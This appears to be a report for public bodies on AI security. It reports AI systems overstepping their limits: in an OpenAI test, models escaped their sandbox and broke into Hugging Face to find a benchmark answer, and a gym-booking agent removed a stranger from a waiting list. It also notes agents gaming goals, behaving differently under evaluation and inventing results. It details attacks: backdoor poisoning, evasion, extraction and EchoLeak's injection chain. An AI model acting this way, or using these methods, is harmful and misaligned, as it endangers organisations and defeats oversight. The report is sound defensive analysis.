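LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, for example 0.1%, to poison a model. This would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports a joint test of this assumption by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

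The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

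Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the attack had worked.

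The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1% of that data.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other sets of experiments. In one, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Fine-tuning is more relevant to a public body that adapts a model to its own work, particularly if contractors supply the examples. However, Souly and colleagues note that there is much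 less research on whether attackers could infiltrate such contractors than on whether they could tamper with the web.

These results are good evidence that a large dataset does not by itself protect a model, but weaker evidence that an attacker could plant a useful backdoor in an assistant that a government uses. Gibberish is easy to measure, but also easy to notice, and it does little for an attacker beyond disrupting the service. The largest of the 72 models was small by current standards, and the researchers tested these models before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted it. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and extra safety training.

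The study also assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training data. An attacker can easily publish 250 web pages but can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that they will pass its filters. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to make this more likely. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy lapsed addresses on a list and replace their content. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by releasing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content, for each page. Anyone who downloads the page can then check that it hasn't changed.

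#### Real cases and defences

Attackers have poisoned working systems, although Vassilev and colleagues consider this difficult because it requires some control over training. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a file-sharing platform, which caused the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify the family.

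All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. Public bodies are therefore most exposed when they regularly retrain models on outsiders' data, such as tax returns, benefit claims or emails that users report as spam. An operator that trains only on its own records, like the grid company in NCSC-IE's scenario, is mainly exposed to insiders.

A team can screen new training data by discarding each example that makes the model less accurate. This helps against crude poisoning but not much against a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary cases almost unchanged. Methods for detecting unusual examples work best when the attacker has supplied a large share of the data, and the 250 documents were a tiny share. The office should therefore also record where each training example came from and keep earlier versions of the model. If it later discovers a backdoor, it can trace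 the examples responsible, remove them and retrain.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the model stays the same and the attacker changes the input. Researchers often write the attacker's problem like this:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r**

Here x is the original input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds to it. The model is f, so f(x + δ) is its output for the altered input, and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and the attacker sets its limit, r, low enough that a person would not notice the change. The attacker adjusts the input to increase the same loss that training adjusts the model to reduce.

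An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by r in the direction that increases the loss, in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each step, trims the total change to each pixel back to at most r. It usually finds a more damaging change.

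A change too small to see can alter a model's answer because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and accepts the photograph if the total is above zero. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Any photograph that scored between −2 and 0 would now pass. Neural networks are more complicated, but close to any one input they often behave enough like this simple model for the attack to work.

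Attackers who don't have a model's weights can send it altered inputs and watch how its answers change. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the real model, because attacks often transfer between models. Some attacks also work on physical objects. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road sign classifier with black and white stickers.

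#### Attackers often use simpler methods

Public services have already faced evasion on a large scale. ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. The count excludes any attempts that ID.me failed to detect. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey got fake driving licences past the company's checks while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

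Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, 100 had been altered by attackers to mislead it. The attackers used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images, which don't require mathematical optimisation. The sample excluded pages that had fooled the detector completely, so the study doesn't measure how common successful evasion is. Still, a public body that tests its identity checks only against mathematically optimised images would not be testing for the most likely attack.

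Anyone who can upload a photograph, send an email or submit a form can attempt evasion, so it concerns every public body that uses a model to screen what outsiders send, including for identity checks, email filtering and fraud detection. False readings pose a related problem for models that use physical sensors.

The best-supported defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs and train the model to classify them correctly. This requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to the input and takes the model's most common answer. For some inputs, it can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result, but it also reduces accuracy. Formal verification can prove similar guarantees mathematically but is too slow for most large models.

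Claims about new defences deserve some suspicion, because one group of researchers broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. For a benefits agency, a second check that does not depend on the image, and so cannot be fooled by a wig, may do more than a more robust face recognition model. The agency could, for example, confirm the applicant's employment record.

### Copying a model

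In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to a model, records the answers and trains a copy on them. If the answers are detailed enough, the attacker can sometimes calculate parts of the model directly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered the internal width of commercial LLMs and a mathematically equivalent version of the weights in one of their layers. Attackers with physical access can also learn about a model from the electromagnetic signals given off by the computer running it.

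Attackers rarely need an exact copy of a model, which is impossible to extract in general. A fraudster who wants to know which claims a model will flag needs only a copy that agrees with it on most claims, and can measure progress by comparing the two on fresh examples. The fraudster can then use the copy as a white-box model for planning evasion, testing thousands of invented claims on it without the agency seeing any of them. Researchers did something similar to the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. They trained a model to imitate the filter and used what they learned to get messages past the real one.

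A public body is more exposed to model extraction the more outsiders can query its model. A tax agency that uses a model internally to choose whom to audit reveals little, because a taxpayer sees one decision, perhaps months later, and an official may have changed it. A website that instantly scores applications is a much easier target. The benefits office with the unmodified open model loses nothing through extraction, because anyone can download the same weights.

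Rate limits slow attackers. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and each account may send 50 a day, it takes 20 days with one account but one day with 20 accounts. A limit therefore works best where opening an account requires proof of identity. It also restricts honest users, such as a charity that checks eligibility for hundreds of people. Returning only a decision, without a score, reveals less to attackers but makes it harder for staff to see which cases were close. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around such limits.

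### Recovering training data

A model can also reveal information about the people whose records it was trained on. The most basic leak is membership, which is whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease and lets other hospitals query it, anyone who can establish that a person's record was used learns that the person has the disease.

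The simplest test uses the same loss as the evasion formula. Training reduces this loss on the records used, so it tends to be lower for them than for new records. The attacker enters what they know about a person, computes the loss from the model's output and the true outcome, and concludes that the person was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. In LiRA, a more reliable method, the attacker trains extra models with and without the record to learn what the output looks like in each case.

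The average accuracy of such an attack can be misleading. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack that finds half of the 100 but wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 50 correct results and 990 false ones, so about 95% of the people it flags were not in the data. An attack that finds only five of the 100 but wrongly flags 0.01% of the others produces about one false result. The second attack identifies far fewer people, but about five in six of its results are correct, so the people it flags are much more likely to have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore report how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate.

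Some attacks reveal more than whether a record was in the training data. An attacker who knows part of a record may be able to infer a missing field. Other attacks estimate facts about the whole dataset, such as the proportion of people from a particular group. LLMs sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers. To measure this, developers can insert made-up strings, known as canaries, into the training data and check how readily the model reproduces them. Larger models tend to memorise more, and attackers who already know more about a document can usually extract more of it.

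Health services, statistics offices and any public body that fine-tunes a model on case files are the most exposed to attacks that recover personal data from models or published statistics. If a body rents a general model and never trains it on its own records, the model cannot leak those records from its training data, but it may still reveal documents it retrieves. Most evidence for these attacks comes from researchers. For example, the US Census Bureau studied whether outsiders could reconstruct people's answers from its published statistics, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

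#### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. In its original form, the condition is:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

M is the calculation, such as training a model, and must include some randomness. D is the dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. S is any set of possible results, and Pr means probability. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ. If ε is 0, the results reveal nothing about whether the person took part. If ε is 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, so an attacker who was 50% sure that someone was in the data could become at most 73% sure.

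Organisations often choose much larger values. The 2020 census used 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. The formula alone would then permit near certainty, but the true leakage may be far lower because the formula describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations also attack their own models, for example with canaries, to measure what leaks in practice.

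A small ε reduces the model's accuracy. The usual training method limits how much each record can change the model and then adds noise, which makes it harder to learn patterns that appear in only a few records. This is a problem for the hospital because patients with unusual complications may be both the easiest to identify and the ones who most need the model to be accurate. Differential privacy also does not stop model extraction, because it protects only the records. In tests, it has done poorly against attacks that estimate facts about whole groups.

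### Suppliers

Many public bodies do not train their own models, so a supplier chooses the training data and any backdoor in the model reaches them too. They also install third-party model files, software packages and frameworks. An attacker can therefore compromise a public body without access to its systems, either through the supplier or by publishing something malicious that developers will download.

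#### Tampered models and packages

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. Its weights may contain a backdoor that activates only when its trigger appears, or its file may contain ordinary malicious code, because some model file formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. Scanners can find much of this code, and formats that store only numbers avoid the problem, but neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the supplier published, but not that the supplier was honest or that nobody had tampered with the model before publication.

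Researchers are trying to detect backdoors by examining a model's internal workings, but Vassilev and colleagues still describe making models robust to this kind of poisoning as a critical open problem. They suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage from a malicious output, as the benefits office's appointments-only key does.

In 2025, attackers whom investigators linked to the state-backed Lazarus Group published a coordinated set of malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. According to NCSC-IE, the attackers posed as recruiters and gave developers coding tasks that required the packages. Developers who completed the tasks on a work computer risked giving the attackers access to their employer's systems. Such attacks threaten any public body that writes software or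 hires contractors to write it, whether or not the software contains AI.

#### Ray and Langflow

Frameworks for running AI are attractive targets because they are often designed to run code. Ray, which attackers exploited in 2024, distributes computing jobs across many machines, so anyone who can submit a job can run a program on machines that may hold training data, model weights and passwords. Ray's users include OpenAI and Uber, according to NCSC-IE.

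Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, has had a series of vulnerabilities. NCSC-IE gives January 2025 as the date of one that exposed thousands of installations, but it links to an entry in the public vulnerability database dated 20 March 2026. That entry is MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), numbered CVE-2026-33017. NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, dated 7 April 2025, describes an older flaw. NCSC-IE may have combined the two, although neither entry is from January 2025.

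The difference between the two flaws matters when deciding whether an installation is safe. Version 1.3.0 fixed the 2025 flaw, but every version before 1.9.0 had the 2026 one. A department that read "January 2025" and had a copy from the following summer might wrongly conclude that no action was needed.

The two flaws are similar. The 2025 flaw was in a function that checked users' code, and the developers fixed it by requiring a login. The 2026 flaw was in a function that builds public workflows, which has to work without a login. This function was supposed to load a stored workflow but also accepted one sent by the visitor. An attacker could put Python code in that workflow, and the server would run it without isolation.

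Attackers have used these flaws and several others.

| Flaw | What an attacker without an account could do | Fixed in | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code on the server | 1.3.0 | On CISA's list of exploited flaws from 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Run code and take over the system | December 2025 update | Active attacks by 29 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code on the server | 1.9.0 | On CISA's list from 25 March 2026 |
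| CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs logins | 1.7.1 | Attempts from 275 internet addresses, 19–31 August 2026 |

The second row comes from an alert by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), and the last from a report by the security company CrowdSec, *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). For the last flaw, CrowdSec advises operators to replace the signing key as well as update, because an attacker who has already copied the key might still be able to forge logins after the update. By late August 2026, CISA's list contained six Langflow flaws, not counting CVE-2026-33497. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, which lets outsiders run code with full control of the server.

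It is harder to say how many organisations attackers have breached. *Pwning the AI Stack*, by the security company VulnCheck, reports more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws, but these were on decoy servers that VulnCheck runs to record attacks, and a few automated programs could account for most of them. VulnCheck also found hundreds of real Langflow servers on the internet that were still vulnerable. That count is a better indication of the remaining exposure, though it does not identify the servers' owners.

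After the earlier fixes, IBM, which now produces Langflow, announced four more flaws on 28 October 2026, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026). Attackers can exploit two of them without an account, and one of those two lets them run any code. A third flaw lets someone with a basic account get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing commands for the server's operating system. The flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only remedy IBM offers is updating to 1.13.0.

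A public body that had installed version 1.9.0 in the spring to stop the attacks listed by CISA was therefore still vulnerable in the autumn. For the 2025 flaw, CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to apply a fix or stop using the product. An agency can meet such a deadline only if it knows where it runs Langflow, and the tool may not appear in its register if a contractor used it to build a chatbot.

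## Prompt injection and agents that hold privileges

Prompt injection does the most harm when the model can do things that the person who wrote the injected text cannot, as with the Langflow assistant that submitted operating system commands for users who had only a basic account. The damage depends partly on whether the model treats the text as an instruction and partly on what the rest of the system lets the model do.

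### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

Specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s on databases that take commands in the language SQL. Suppose a benefits website finds a claim by pasting the surname a visitor types into a ready-made SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change the command so that it returns everyone's claims. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a gap for the surname and sending the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a name to look up.

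An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Everything it receives forms one sequence of tokens, and it produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers can put markers around a document to show that it is data, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions inside the markers, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore them.

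The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, argues that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a fix that does not exist. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

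Filters do not fully prevent prompt injection. An attacker can get past a filter that blocks known phrases by rewording the instruction. A trained classifier does better but still makes mistakes. If it catches 99% of malicious messages and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. A parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection however many times an attacker tries. Filters are still worth having, partly because an attacker who needs many attempts leaves traces. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls for this reason.

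David C prefers to compare an LLM to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. This judgement is based on how current models work and does not rule out that future models could do better. The worry behind it comes from the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

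### What system design can contain

Others accept that injections will sometimes succeed but think a well-designed system can stop them from doing harm. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model produces.

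Microsoft's Spotlighting is a probabilistic defense that marks outside text so the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's request. An application can put a random delimiter at each end of the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the text in a form that the model can read but that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text, and the model usually complies.

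A deterministic defence works outside the model, so the wording of the injected text makes no difference. For example, the application can refuse to show links to unapproved websites or withhold confidential files from the model. Where no such rule is practical, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

David C recommends that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. At the benefits office, an assistant that had opened a claimant's letter could then do only what that claimant may do, such as check their own case or book their own appointment. A program outside the model has to enforce the drop, since an injected instruction could make the model ignore it.

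The rule is safe but restrictive, so researchers are looking for designs that let assistants do more. For example, an assistant could fix its list of steps before it opens the letter, so that the letter could affect the details of an appointment but not add a payment. Microsoft's research system FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

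David C also wants deterministic limits on what a system can do, so the two sides partly agree. It is still unclear how much useful work a system can do within such limits. They protect well against theft and unauthorised actions, but do little when the harm comes from the model's answer itself. The recruiter's model has to read the CV to score it, and a candidate can inflate that score without using any tools or privileges. A tool that summarises case files for officials has the same weakness. For these uses, the organisation has to check the output against other evidence, accept the risk, or do without the LLM.

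### EchoLeak, from email to data loss

Researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack path from public sources:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email without malware. Its instructions read like a request to a colleague, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts does not flag them.
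2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's emails and files, and adds the attacker's email to the model's input alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites, but its filter misses links in a less common format.
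4. The employee's app tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears. Requesting the image also sends the data in its address, so the employee does not have to click on anything.
5. The app loads images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through an approved Microsoft service, which fetches the outside address and delivers the data to the attacker's server.

The email also tells Copilot not to cite it, so the employee sees at most a broken image. The attacker never logs in to the organisation's systems, and Copilot can already read whatever the employee can. The decisive breach of a trust boundary happens at step 2, when the attacker's text enters the model's input alongside internal documents.

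Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Unlike Langflow users, Microsoft's customers had nothing to install, but for about four months they were using a product with a critical flaw that they did not know about and could not have fixed themselves.

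According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips links in the less common format and embedded images from incoming messages, and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. These changes block the attack at particular steps, but the underlying weakness remains because they do not teach the model to tell instructions from data. Microsoft has since fixed another Copilot flaw that let outsiders obtain information. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, it classes that flaw as command injection, the same general category as EchoLeak.

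Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but it was researchers who extracted the data, in a demonstration. EchoLeak was also not the first attack of its kind on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let a malicious email make Copilot collect information from the victim's inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

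Reddy and Gujral did not run any experiments, so their chart of which defences would have stopped which steps is informed opinion. Their simplest proposal is still convincing. If Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal matters, the attack would fail at step 2. However, employees could not then ask Copilot to compare a new supplier's emailed quote with the department's budget, unless they could make an exception for that message.

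Milder prompt injection in ordinary use is better documented. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a visitor clicks such a button, the prompts are meant to store an instruction in the memory of the visitor's AI assistant, for example to treat the company as a trusted source. An official who clicked one and used the assistant months later to compare suppliers might get a biased answer without knowing why.

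### Five groups of risk in the joint guidance

Copilot could not send email on its own, so EchoLeak's attacker needed an elaborate way to get the data out. An agent that can send messages, approve payments or delete files gives attackers a shorter path. The most detailed official advice on such systems is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It was published on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guidance groups the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and illustrates each group with an invented scenario.

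#### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the privilege scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, and sends carefully crafted requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments.

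The agent has become a confused deputy, using its authority to approve a payment for an attacker who has none. The payment system receives a valid request from a genuine agent, so no alert goes off and the logs look normal. A team that ranked the components one by one would probably have put the compromised tool near the bottom, even though it gave the attacker access to everything the agent could reach. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the same can happen between agents when one with few permissions supplies input to one with many.

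#### The other four groups

Design and configuration risks come from choices that make a system vulnerable before any attack begins. In the scenario, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets. It grants the component broad access at start-up without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old approval and gives it access to sensitive account functions. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

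In the behaviour scenario, an agent installs software updates and can write to any part of the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete logs. Like the procurement agent, this agent is a confused deputy, so a mapping team should not expect the risk groups to be separate. The behaviour group also includes problems that need no attacker. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

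Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. A small coordination fault can cause several agents to pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents may invent results that others accept as true. An agent may then select a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. Attackers can make this more likely by giving the tool a persuasive description, since agents select such tools more often.

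Accountability is harder to establish when several agents share a task. If a payment goes wrong after one agent planned it, another retrieved the records and a third carried it out, investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused the error. The logs are scattered, long and repetitive. Rerunning the request may not help either, because the agents might act differently the second time.

### The main measures

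The agencies recommend dozens of measures, many of them ordinary good practice in IT security. Four matter most for agents with privileges.

**Separate identities.** Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys instead of sharing an account with other agents or staff. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Separate identities let the organisation give each agent only the permissions it needs and cut off one agent without stopping the rest. They do not prevent confused deputy attacks, because the attacker works through an agent whose identity is genuine.

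A central program should check an agent's permissions on every request, so that an earlier approval does not carry over. This would have stopped the attack on the support agent. It would not have stopped the attack on the procurement agent if the program checked only whether that agent may approve payments, because it may. A false payment is much harder to get through if the program also compares the supplier, amount and bank account with the original order.

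**Human approval of high-stakes actions.** A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Using several agents adds less protection if they run on the same model and read the same document, because one injection could work on all of them.

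Human approval has limits too. An official who spends one minute on each of 400 daily requests needs six hours and 40 minutes, and will probably start to approve them without much thought. An official who sees only the agent's summary of a purchase relies on text that an attacker may have influenced. Approval works best when there are few requests and the official can see the original documents.

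**Staged deployment.** An organisation should start by giving an agent limited access and little autonomy, expand both as the organisation gains experience, and reduce them after failures. This is a good way to discover errors but a weaker test against attackers, who have little reason to attack an agent that can only draft letters and may wait until it can make payments. A year without incidents at the first stage is therefore weak evidence that the next stage is secure, so each expansion needs its own map of attack paths and its own tests.

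The agencies also recommend that developers arrange the model's input in a clear hierarchy of instructions and that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are. Both measures may help, but they rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and according to David C, it cannot enforce that separation. They should therefore supplement the permission checks, not replace them.

### Low-risk tasks in high-risk places

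The agencies begin by observing that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. A few paragraphs later, they tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), published in July, opens with the same observation.

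The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first describes what organisations do and the second what they should do. A power company could also use an agent for harmless office work. But an agent that supports a mission-critical capability is hard to describe as low-risk, and the agencies do not tell organisations that already have one to withdraw it. If agents did only low-risk work, there would also be little need for much of the agencies' advice, such as having people approve high-impact actions or having agents prove cryptographically that their code is unmodified.

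In the guidance's conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This suggests that "only" is a default for now and that the measures are conditions for moving beyond low-risk tasks. The agencies probably mean this, but an operator could quote the introduction to reject a project and the conclusion to approve the same project.

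The default is also hard to apply because the risk depends more on an agent's access than on its task. EchoLeak turned the seemingly harmless task of summarising emails into a way to steal internal documents. A public body should therefore classify an agent by the most damaging action its credentials permit and by who can supply the text it reads.

### How agencies have developed the advice

In its own advice from May 2026, the UK's NCSC focused on whether organisations are ready to deploy an agent rather than on which tasks are low-risk. It told them not to deploy an agent unless they can understand, monitor and contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On a strict reading, few agents would pass this test, because the joint guidance describes their decisions as opaque. An appendix to the joint guidance also tells organisations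 to use only components they fully understand. The commentary site Haunted Lighthouse (2026) considers the joint guidance more demanding than its headline advice suggests and recommends using the appendix as a checklist.

ASD returned to the subject on 24 July, after a test by OpenAI went beyond its intended limits. OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark that measures the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to help them reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test shows what the models can do rather than how they behave in ordinary use.

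The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI, but to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It also said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defence. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's NCSC, also encourages defenders to use agents. But defending a network is a sensitive task. An agent that does it may need access to security logs and perhaps the power to disconnect machines, which would also make it a valuable target. ASD acknowledged part of this problem in its May 2026 guidance for cyber defenders, warning that excessive access and untrusted inputs can turn a poorly designed AI system into a new attack path.

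On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a much smaller incident. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user had reserved them further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. No attacker was involved, so this was a failure rather than an attack. The directorate told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. Booking a gym class seems low-risk, but the harm fell on a stranger, whom neither the user nor the assistant's developer would necessarily have considered when judging the risk.

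The UK's NCSC has since given more weight to autonomy. In interim advice of 20 August, it told organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes three levels, in which an agent only suggests actions for a human to take, acts with a human approving each step, or acts alone. The controls become stricter with each level. This approach is easier to apply than a ban on everything above low risk, because operators can use it to decide what to do with agents they already have. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

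### Operators and critics

Many organisations are already putting agents into production while standards and controls remain unsettled, according to Cunningham (2026) of the security company Darktrace. Darktrace sells security products and has an interest in saying so, but the six agencies make much the same observation. Some organisations may not have deliberately chosen to adopt agents. British government guidance in *AI Insights* (March 2026) describes agents as increasingly embedded in everyday software, where they draft documents and manage schedules. A department could therefore acquire an agent through a software update, before anyone has asked whether its tasks are low-risk.

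Published criticism of the agencies' advice has been mild, and much of it comes from security companies. Rajeev Raghunarayan of Averlon told Information Security Buzz in May that the NCSC had understood the main issue but that network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions. An agent that can reach the internet may download a program when it does not know how to complete a task, and that program could be malicious.

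Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's August advice recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default where possible and allowing only those it needs. For higher-risk uses, it recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. The NCSC also warns that agents may find flaws in the sandbox, as OpenAI's models had done with the software around their test. It therefore advises organisations to use several layers of isolation, according to DIGIT, and to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

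## AI in industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and railways depend on industrial control systems, the part of operational technology that measures and adjusts physical processes. An attacker who misleads AI in such a system may be able to damage equipment or injure people. Control networks also differ from office networks in ways that rule out some of the usual defences.

### How control networks differ from office networks

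The operators of a control system care first about physical safety and keeping the process running, while office IT departments put much of their effort into keeping information confidential. Staff who suspect that someone has hacked an office server can unplug it and investigate, but unplugging the controller of a chlorine pump could leave a town's water untreated.

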